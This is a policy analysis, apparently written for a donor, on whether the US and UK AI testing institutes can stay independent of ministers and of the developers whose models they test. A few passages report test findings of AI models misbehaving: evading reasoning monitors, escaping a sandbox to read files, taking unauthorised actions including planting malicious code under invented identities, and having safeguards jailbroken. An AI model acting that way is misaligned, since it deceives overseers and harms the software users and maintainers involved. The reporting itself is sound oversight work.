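Specialists are likely to distrust a testing team if ministers can bury or change its findings. This power also matters to anyone who would fund a civil service without backing the politicians in charge of it. The US centre is the best test so far of whether an evaluation body can stay separate, because in January 2025 it passed from the president who created it to one who rejected much of his predecessor's AI policy. Reporters have followed it closely since then, though several of their most serious claims come from unnamed officials.

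### From Biden to Trump

The Commerce Department set up the centre in November 2023 on Joe Biden's instructions. After Donald Trump returned to office, observers expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from its name and complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's parent agency, NIST, began describing it as industry's main point of contact (NIST, 2025).

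Its mission moved further over the next year. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas in slides from March 2026. Two were about spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, one was about tracking competition with China, and two concerned security. The current mission statement adds the diplomatic task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A donor who had paid for a post at the AI Safety Institute in 2024 would have ended up supporting an office that also promotes American technology abroad, even if the work of that post stayed the same.

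The technical work changed much less. The centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and another in May 2026, when it also announced new agreements with AI companies. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, was still its head of AI safety.

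### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a story in the conservative news site The Daily Signal, gives the department's account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

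MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to national security. The department has not confirmed this explanation, but its own account does not contradict it.

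Whatever the motive, which is disputed, the episode shows that the centre's political superiors could drop its chosen head in less than a week without giving a public reason or finding that he had done anything wrong.

When Fall resigned in July after three months, a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. The department's statement in April, as Mitchell quotes it, called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by November. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has filled in. He at least has a mandate from outside the administration, since the Senate confirmed him to his NIST post in May, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026).

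### What the centre can still publish

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

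A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the US centre to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The centre would keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

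The centre published findings on two models after the reported instruction, so the Associated Press and others were too sweeping when they later wrote that it had stopped publishing. On 17 July CAISI (2026), as the centre was then called, released key findings from its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, followed later that month.

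Even these releases may have left out tests that the administration itself had requested. Its 2025 AI Action Plan asked the centre to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about reports that the centre's latest evaluations no longer included these tests.

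The evidence does not establish that the White House releases bad news about Chinese models and withholds bad news about American ones. The centre's best-known public assessments before June 2026 were also about Chinese models, so the later pattern may have little to do with the instruction. The GLM-5.2 findings were also somewhat awkward for Washington, which wants to dominate the technology, because they suggested that the American lead was short. The centre judged that the model, released in June, roughly matched an American model from December in overall ability and one from February in cyberattacks.

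No source, named or unnamed, has said that anyone altered a finding, though critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that it could happen. The unnamed officials describe an instruction to keep results private, which a donor might see as a lesser fault. For users of an unsafe model, withheld results are little better than altered ones, unless the centre has warned the developer or another agency that can act.

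### A small part in a large decision

On Friday 12 June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company took them offline altogether. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Sy and Hudgins of the US broadcaster PBS called the move unprecedented. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House said it had learned that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access to one of the models, Mythos.

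The decision formally belonged to the Commerce Department, which is the centre's parent agency. Transformer reported that in practice it came out of a struggle between people the president listened to, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that their evaluations had little effect on the outcome.

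Other accounts of that month are consistent with this. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross and an economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, as competing or working together to shape AI policy. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* notes that the White House's July announcement of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, did not name the centre among the agencies involved.

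The export controls are weaker evidence of neglect than they first appear, because the White House said it was worried about who had obtained Mythos. Tests can show how much damage a model could do if misused, but not who has access to it. A decision that depended on what a model can do, such as whether to delay its release, would be better evidence. Transformer says the centre also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but gives fewer details of that case.

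### Towards the White House

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government, and the centre took its third name. Days later he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the competition regulator and the federal personnel office, and that all of them answer to Trump and Wiles. The article does not name Raman among the leaders.

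On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The summary carried by CNA attributes the plan to an unnamed White House official, who said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. In November two former officials, also unnamed, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. The two accounts may describe the same change, although The Information reported a formal transfer rather than an informal request. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions.

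The Information also reported a claim that has had less attention. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be about April, the month Burns arrived and left. If that is right, the White House was helping to run the centre long before the autumn, and Cairncross was already one of its managers when he reportedly helped to stop its reports. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, seems to have understood the arrangement this way, because he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, with a copy to Lutnick, when he wanted the centre to be able to publish again.

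### The argument for moving closer

Some people who welcome the move told the Associated Press that testers who work closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. The events of June partly support this view. The centre had what Transformer calls some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and had tested the model in question, but hardly any decision-makers seem to have used the results. Testers who work in the White House might at least be present when decisions are made.

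Britain also offers some evidence that personal ties to the centre of power need not stop a testing body from publishing, at least while the people in power want its work to be seen. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. Transformer considers the institute more influential across government than its American counterpart, and reports that it shares its findings with regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute has kept publishing throughout.

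The promised money has not arrived. In November the US centre's allocation was still $10 million a year, a figure set by Congress. The administration's approach also reduces trust. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion, and so gives less attention to risks to consumers and civil rights. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI.

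Supporters and critics of the move mean different things by influence. Supporters hope that findings will reach the president sooner, while critics fear that the president's instructions will reach the evaluators just as quickly. Both could happen. Regular access to the minister for the ministry's engineers would be an encouraging sign for the foundation in the invented case, provided the engineers could still tell outsiders what they had told him.

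### What Congress has protected

The centre has supporters in both parties. Budd argued that its published research helps American companies and exposes weaknesses in Chinese models. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the loss of two directors, the removal of testing agreements from the department's website and the halt to publication. In April, 26 organisations, including universities, advocacy groups and a software industry association, wrote to leaders of the House appropriations committee to ask for more money for NIST and the centre (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Members of both parties have also backed bills that would establish the centre in law.

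This support is good evidence that the centre will survive, and it probably helps explain why the budget has held steady. It is weaker evidence that the centre is separate from the government. Senators and representatives could not keep Burns in his job, and the Associated Press still described the centre's research as unpublished five months after the reported instruction. Budd asked for publication only "to the extent possible", and also for more work with the NSA.

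Congress may soon push harder. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that a bipartisan group of House members has formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The investigations Democrats have signalled so far mostly concern chip exports, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and government surveillance. The centre may benefit from hearings on those subjects, though it does not seem to be a subject itself.

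### Britain's institute has no better legal protection

UK AISI does not owe its freedom to stronger rules. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that ministers created it in November 2023 by their own decision, without legislation. Its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, first from general AI safety to national security concerns, and then when it was formally renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Bias, discrimination and wider harms to society fell outside its scope. Rost attributes these changes to political rather than technical decisions.

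Rost scored six arrangements for governing AI on criteria from political theory. He judged UK AISI's accountability "adequate" because it publishes evaluations and answers to a parliamentary committee. He judged its legitimacy and resilience "strained" because it has no basis in law and nothing would replace it if it lost political support. Its free testing software, Inspect, would still be available if UK AISI closed, but it could not make anyone act on the results. These are one researcher's ratings, and he says others could reasonably score borderline cases differently.

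In practice, the UK's AI Security Institute publishes a good deal about leading companies' models. According to Digital Today, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of its hardest hacking tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos, and completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. In July 2026 the institute released results for two Chinese models that anyone can download. AI companies also cite its work. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6's safety and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable both listed several weaknesses that the institute had found and none that the US centre had found.

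The two bodies do differ, but they have not faced the same pressure to soften their results. When UK AISI reports that a model is good at hacking, the model usually comes from an American or Chinese company, so the finding does British ministers little harm and makes Britain look competent. The US centre has to test companies that its own government is counting on for economic growth. Publishing a result that damaged a British company, or a system that British ministers had just bought for the health service, would be much stronger evidence of UK AISI's freedom. In October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

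### Signs that outsiders can check

Donors can check some signs of separation from outside, though they can't observe what happens inside a minister's office. The table compares both bodies on five of these signs.

| Sign | US centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head | Commerce Department; unnamed sources say the White House had Burns removed | The government; the interim director came from GCHQ |
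| Who decides what to publish | White House officials, according to unnamed sources; some results on Chinese models still appear | The institute publishes often, but ministers could stop it |
| Who sets the mandate | The president and commerce secretary | Ministers |
| Can findings embarrass the government? | Yes, since it tests American companies; few such findings reach the public | Less often, since most models it tests are foreign |
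| Do findings change decisions? | Companies fix flaws; little effect on the June export controls | Companies fix flaws; regulators and the cyber agency use its work |

Neither body would pass a test of separation on appointments or mandate, because elected politicians control both. That is normal in a democracy, where voters may reasonably expect a new government to change what public offices do. A tax authority or a weather service also works to a mandate that politicians set. A donor that insisted on complete separation could fund hardly any government office.

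A donor can learn more from what the body publishes, and most from findings that embarrass the government. A government can easily let its testers publish flattering results, so ten harmless papers are weaker evidence of independence than one embarrassing paper. If no such paper exists, outsiders can't tell whether the testers found nothing embarrassing or somebody held it back. A donor could learn more by asking the body which models it tested in a given year and comparing the list with what it published.

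The last sign can also mislead, because findings might change decisions when the security service finds them useful. The US centre's findings have already changed what companies do. OpenAI, for example, fixed two security holes in July 2025. The findings may also come to affect what agencies buy, since NIST lists an agreement under which the centre supports AI evaluation in federal procurement. A foundation would want to know which decisions changed.

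The American record partly supports the civil-service argument. Over nearly two years under a new president, the centre kept its expert staff, budget and tests, but politicians changed its mission, its leaders and, by most accounts, how freely it could publish. That record offers some comfort to a foundation that mainly wants a country to have people who can test AI models, but not to one that wants the public to learn the results.

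### What two democracies cannot show

There is evidence of interference in Washington because officials could speak to reporters and newspapers could print what they said. Khanna demanded explanations, Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish, and voters could change the majority in Congress. In the hypothetical case, where the government has jailed opposition leaders, an official who leaked an order to suppress a report might go to prison. Years without complaints from the ministry's engineers would therefore be weak evidence that they were free from interference.

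The consequences for staff also differ. Burns lost a job, and researchers with his experience can usually find a better-paid one. An engineer in an authoritarian state who refuses to share a weakness with the security service may have more to lose, and may not be free to leave the country. Christiano and his colleagues went on testing under two presidents, but that is weak evidence of what such an engineer would do under pressure.

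If a testing body in a democracy can lose its freedom to publish this quickly, one under an authoritarian government plausibly has even less. It is less clear that the government would also interfere more with the tests themselves, since a ruler who fears cyberattacks may want honest answers from his engineers and give them plenty of room to find them, as long as they report only to him. The American and British cases can't settle this or show how often interference happens, because there are only two of them, both bodies are three years old, and each has been through a single change of governing party.

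## Do public evaluations and company donations lend credibility to developers?

AI companies, as well as ministers, may gain credibility when a public body does good work. When UK AISI tests a model, the developer can tell customers that government experts have examined it. When a company helps fund the institute's research programmes, its name appears in the government's press releases. A test can embarrass the company, but a donation rarely does, so evidence about one is of little use for judging the other.

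### From the test to the launch announcement

The developer usually controls how the public first hears of an evaluation result. UK AISI gives its findings to the company first, and the company then publishes a system card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a system card as a technical report on how a developer built, tested and released a system. Reporters can draw on the card, and sales staff can quote it.

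Press coverage of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, shows how a bad test result can reach the public alongside the developer's reassurances. According to SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public*, UK AISI tested the launch version and within a few hours found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round the safeguards. It worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and after about two days the testers had extended it to attacks with several steps. The article was about how Anthropic planned to prevent misuse, and it reported this result close to the company's assurance that no universal jailbreak had been found.

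UK AISI has a smaller part in other cards. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the institute's tests on a cyber range (a practice network for attacks) alongside five other evaluations. It concludes that the model is better at cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5. In the same passage, Anthropic says it has relaxed one safeguard, on work with source-code vulnerabilities. The outside tests are therefore part of the evidence for a commercial decision that UK AISI did not make.

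OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites internal and external testing as evidence that the model resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor. OpenAI also admits in the card that Astra can sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning. According to the news site Forkast, UK AISI reported that Astra attacked software supply chains in simulated environments, where it wrote malicious code and created fake identities.

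A developer can also decide how serious an outsider's finding sounds. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment where it was running, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, which may be right, but the company was assessing its own product.

Much less of the US centre's work reaches the public. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. NIST hoped the agreements would lead to "voluntary product improvements", but because these are voluntary, developers are free to ignore what the testers find.

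### Whether a test should make people trust the company

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) collects several opinion polls showing that Americans want outsiders to check AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent favoured compulsory independent safety standards for developers, even if AI development slowed down. Independent verification organisations would be licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. In a survey by Fathom, a group that promotes such organisations, 67 per cent had a positive impression of the idea.

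People may want outside tests without trusting a company more for having had one. To measure that effect, researchers could show randomly chosen people different versions of the same launch announcement. One would not mention testing, another would say that UK AISI had tested the model, and a third would add that the testers got past the safeguards within hours. The third version matters most because readers might trust the company more for admitting a fault or less for having one. Corporate buyers would be better subjects than the general public, who seldom read system cards. The polls in Kalkar and colleagues' paper make no such comparison.

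Whether people *should* trust a tested model more depends on what its developer did with the results. Suppose 100 developers each submit a model to a public tester. Twenty of the models have a serious flaw, and the tester finds it in 15. Five flawed models reach the market if the developers fix everything the tester reports, and 20 do if they ignore the reports. Either way, all 100 developers can truthfully say that a government body tested their model. That statement helps a customer judge a model only if she also knows whether developers act on the findings.

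Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluation finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluators examined, and never to a developer, a family of models or a brand. On that view, UK AISI's work on Fable 5 gives people no reason to trust Anthropic's next model, let alone Anthropic as a company.

### Safety-washing

Critics use the word safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, for safety work that a company does mainly for its reputation. Good publicity doesn't prove that reputation was the main motive, because a company can also get it from tests it would have wanted anyway. Outsiders cannot see a company's motives, but they can observe what it does when a finding costs it money or embarrasses it.

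In January 2025, TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* reported that UK AISI often disclosed neither its results nor whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. More evidence has become public since then. Anthropic says it changed its defences because of the institute's findings, and OpenAI promptly repaired ChatGPT Agent after the US centre's tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

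A company that only wanted to look safe would have little reason to give skilled testers its unfinished safeguards, so "safety-washing" does not describe these programmes as a whole. It better describes some uses of them, such as when a salesman uses UK AISI's reputation by telling a hospital that the British government has tested his model, but omits that the testers broke its safeguards. UK AISI can limit this by publishing its own results at the same time as the company does.

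### Access that a company can withdraw

Developers voluntarily let UK AISI test their models, so a developer that dislikes the institute's work can stop cooperating. The testers know this even if no developer threatens to do so.

TIME reported that in 2023 the British government asked the leading companies for their models' weights, and the companies refused because giving them to one government would encourage others to ask. Officials dropped the request, partly because they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They also came to believe that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them. In return, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests on their servers, which made it harder for the companies to adjust a model to pass.

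In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of the actions involved the previous model, Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

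The timing makes it tempting to see a punishment, but Anthropic had other possible reasons:

- UK AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the company's cyber safeguards, so Anthropic may have worried about containment. It had already paused some outside cyber tests.
- Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. This explanation is weaker, because the same was true of Mythos 5 and UK AISI had tested that.
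- The White House had asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, as Politico reported two weeks after the refusal became public.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that access returned after 17 days. If the White House's request was the reason, a foreign government also has leverage over the British testers, which is a different problem from a company protecting its reputation.

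Companies' power over the testers has limits. Refusing access brings bad publicity, as Anthropic found when the Financial Times reported the concern in Whitehall. A developer that wants to quote an independent tester also needs people to believe that the tester is independent. UK AISI published its findings about Mythos 5 even though it knew it would want access to the next model, which is good evidence that it had not been intimidated. But fear of losing access would mostly affect things that outsiders cannot see, such as whether staff propose a test or soften a paragraph.

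A company may also be able to choose a more agreeable tester, since each private evaluator, however good its work, gives developers an alternative to UK AISI. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely control who the evaluators are, what they examine, who pays them and what the public learns. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access much like an employee's, and disagreements over publication soon followed.

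### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, through which UK AISI and its partners fund outside research, is the best place to see what company money does. The fund opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026 it added £12 million and announced its first 60 grants (UK AI Security Institute, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The new total of £27 million works out at £450,000 a project.

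Figures have been published for only a few of the backers. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (UK government) reports OpenAI's £5.6 million, and *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (UK government) lists Amazon's cloud credits. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) gives the Canadian sum.

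| Backer | Type | Published contribution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI developer | £5.6m ($7.5m) |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud company | Up to £5m in computing credits |
| Anthropic | AI developer | Computing resources; no figure |
| Microsoft | AI developer and cloud company | Funding; no figure |
| CIFAR, with the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research institute and public body | $1m, presumably Canadian |
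| UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | British public bodies | No separate figures |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Public body | No figure |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Philanthropic funders | No figures |
| Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | Investors | No figures |

OpenAI's gift is about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the money the fund added in February. It is unclear whether the £27 million includes Amazon's credits. If it does, the two companies together supply up to 39 per cent. Anthropic's and Microsoft's contributions would raise the companies' share further.

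In return, the companies got a good deal of public praise. The government named OpenAI and Microsoft in the headline of its announcement, and the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, called their support "invaluable". Microsoft received this praise even though no one had told the public how much it was giving. The announcement listed the Australian government's institute further down, among the other backers.

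### What the donors can influence

UK AISI's researchers made the first selection, scoring more than 800 applications from 42 countries for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team strength. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel then assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), researchers who had helped an applicant could not sit on the panel, and the institute considered conflicts of interest from the start.

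Donors still had a way to influence which projects were funded. UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to score full applications by its own criteria before the final decision, but does not specify how much those scores would count. The Canadian money went to four Canadian projects, so a backer could evidently direct its contribution towards work it preferred.

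The position of each company differs:

- OpenAI joined after applications had closed. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed the fund to support more projects that had already passed review. The dates make this easy to believe for the first round.
- Anthropic was a backer from the beginning, so the 2025 rules allowed it to score proposals. Whether it did so is not public.
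- Amazon could have scored proposals too. Its credits also give it a commercial interest, because researchers who build their experiments on its cloud may stay there as paying customers.
- Microsoft joined with OpenAI in February 2026 and has published no comparable statement about its role.

A donor might also influence what gets published. UK AISI told applicants that it would decide any publication restrictions case by case, depending on the funder, and that projects with venture capital might face limits on commercially sensitive material. Grant holders keep the intellectual property but give the Alignment Project a free licence to use it and pass it on. The fund also bars them from spending its money on lobbying.

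Companies have a softer influence through the advisory board, which guides the fund's direction and research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that one adviser, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board. Another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio is also an adviser, and one of the grants went to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. Advisers have no vote on grants under the published process, and such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but a sceptic could reasonably ask which advisers recused themselves and when.

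ARIA, the public research agency that backs the fund, faces similar questions. When ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a role at Anthropic and planned to keep his public post, a House of Commons committee said this "creates a clear conflict of interest". City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* complained more broadly that heavy reliance on corporate partners raises questions about independence.

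None of this money pays UK AISI to test its donors' models. Economists at Yale and MIT are using their grants to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training easier to predict. Neither team decides whether OpenAI's next product is safe to release. If OpenAI withdrew, outside researchers would lose grants and the institute would lose part of a prominent programme, but no tester would lose a salary. A company that paid the testers' wages, or supplied the computers they used to examine its model, would have much more direct influence over them.

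The separation is incomplete because the same institute runs the fund and tests the models. This gives its managers a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which they would not have if a research council gave out the grants.

### Moral seduction

Research on company auditors gives some reason to think a donation could affect the judgement of people who work at UK AISI, even though they would probably say, sincerely, that it could not. Companies hire and pay the auditors who check their accounts. In 2006, after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Don Moore, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues used the term "moral seduction" for a gradual process in which honest professionals come to see things their client's way without noticing. They argued that outright corruption was not the main danger.

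An auditor who faces an unclear case gives a good client the benefit of the doubt. That defensible decision becomes the starting point for the next one, and after some years she approves accounts that would once have shocked her, without ever feeling that she is doing wrong. In experiments, professional auditors judged doubtful accounts more leniently when they merely imagined that the company had hired them. If the bias is unconscious, good character and a code of ethics are weak protection against it.

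UK AISI is better placed than an auditor in the most important respect, since taxpayers pay its staff. But it depends on developers for access, hires some of their former researchers, and has at times met OpenAI weekly. These conditions can lead its staff to share the developers' outlook. Any effect on its evaluations would vary with the kind of work. A friendly tester cannot easily change whether an agent completes an attack on a practice network, but has much more discretion in choosing which risks to examine, deciding whether a weakness is serious enough to delay a launch, or wording the summary that the company will quote.

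This is an analogy, not a finding about AI testers. A donor's money should be kept away from the people who judge its products, even if UK AISI's staff are unbiased. How to do that depends on the conditions attached to the gift.

### What would replace company support

Supporters of the present arrangements reply that tests with unflattering results can hardly be a public relations exercise. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. This is strong evidence against the claim that testers are captured. It is weaker evidence that companies gain no undeserved credit, because many people will hear that the government tested a model but never hear the results. Some tests also find nothing new. Two sources told TIME that UK AISI found no previously unknown significant risks when it examined Google's Gemini Ultra before release.

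They also argue that refusing help from companies would mean less safety work. This is true of access, because without it UK AISI would have to wait until a model was on sale, when the developer has less chance to fix it. The argument is much weaker for cash. OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects at the fund's average grant, which is a real benefit, but the government could have paid for them itself if it had wanted to keep company money out. The extra £120 million that the Treasury announced in October 2026 is more than 20 times OpenAI's contribution.

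The funding may not continue. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants that summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute not to become a research funder, because its technical staff are scarce and other bodies can give out grants. Following that advice would also end the awkward situation in which the institute raises money from developers whose models it tests.

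The remaining reply is that companies would otherwise police themselves. In September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. CBS News reports that they committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including their own evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. The standards are voluntary. Donald Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

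The controls that CBS News lists do not include testing by a public body. If the accord is the realistic alternative, there is a strong case for keeping UK AISI in the process, even though developers get some good publicity from it. An outside firm that the developer hired and paid would have all the difficulties of a company auditor and, unlike a public body, would not have to answer to Parliament.

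Legislators can also make evaluations mandatory. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law that will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. When every developer must be tested, no developer can present testing as a sign of unusual responsibility or punish the tester by refusing to be tested. California has been more cautious, passing a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation but doesn't require developers to use them.

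## Do joint testing and outside inspection lend standing to a government?

Foreign officials follow AI testing much more closely than most citizens do. They decide whom to invite to technical meetings and which governments to trust with a warning, so a government might join international tests partly to look like a serious partner. Such tests began only in 2024, but governments have let foreigners inspect other things for decades, and election observation has the longest record.

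### Why governments that cheat invite observers

Some leaders invite foreign observers to elections they plan to rig. *Catch Us If You Can*, by the political scientist Susan Hyde (2011), traces the practice of inviting observers to governments that were becoming democratic and wanted other countries to believe it, because a democratic reputation had begun to bring rewards from abroad. An honest government risked little by inviting observers, and the invitation set it apart from governments with something to hide. As more governments sent invitations, a refusal began to look like an admission of cheating. By the mid-2000s, observers were attending roughly four in five national elections outside the long-established democracies.

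In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, Hyde describes a choice faced by undemocratic leaders who present themselves as democratic. They could refuse election observers and look guilty, or invite them and risk exposure. Many invited them and cheated in ways that were harder to detect.

If 60 honest governments and 40 cheating ones all invite election observers, other countries can't use the invitation to tell them apart. If the observers expose half the cheats, 80 governments get a clean report and 60 of those are honest, so a clean report raises the chance that a government is honest from 60 to 75 per cent. If the observers expose only four cheats, the chance rises to 62.5 per cent. If friendly observers approve every election, it stays at 60 per cent.

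Real observers make some difference. Hyde found that in the first round of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, the sitting president's share of the vote was about six percentage points lower at polling stations that observers visited. But governments that cheat also adapt. In 2012 Hyde told The Daily Universe, a student newspaper at Brigham Young University, that manipulation was becoming less direct and that governments were trying to conceal it. According to the newspaper's *unintentional implications of international election monitoring are concerning* (2012), some undemocratic states had earned a democratic rating after inviting observers, and Hyde named Nicaragua as one.

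Governments can also choose more lenient inspectors. When Azerbaijan re-elected its president in 2013, observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe reported serious flaws in the count, while a mission from a group of former Soviet republics approved the vote. Political scientists have called missions like the second one "zombie" monitors. A government can still quote their verdicts to the public even if specialists discount them.

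Election observers judge how the host government behaved, whereas joint AI testers judge a model. A report on how well a chatbot resists fraud in Kiswahili can neither reveal that the government arrested an opposition leader nor clear it of doing so. Such a report therefore gives foreign officials no reason to think better of the government's conduct in general.

### When inspectors need the countries they rank

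The World Bank's Doing Business report, the index that Georgia climbed in the 2000s, scored countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate irregularities, found that staff had changed data in two editions.

In the draft of the 2018 edition, China had fallen to 85th. Chinese officials had complained about the country's ranking, and the Bank's leaders pressed the team to look again. Staff adjusted several figures, and the published report put China 78th, the same as the year before. The Bank was asking its member governments for more capital at the time and expected China to play a large part in the talks. In the 2020 edition, changes to Saudi Arabia's figures moved it past Jordan to the top of a list of the most improved countries. WilmerHale thought a Bank official had probably wanted to reward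 Saudi Arabia, which was paying the Bank for advice.

Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and head of the International Monetary Fund by 2021, denied putting improper pressure on staff. The Fund's board reviewed the matter and kept her on, and the Bank scrapped the ranking.

The complaints show that a powerful government thought its rank worth defending, even though the change was only seven places. They don't show that investors or other governments would have treated China differently at 85th. The more useful lesson for anyone setting up an international AI evaluation comes from the Bank's dependence on its members. The staff knew what the Bank needed from China and the figures left some room for judgement, so nobody had to bribe them.

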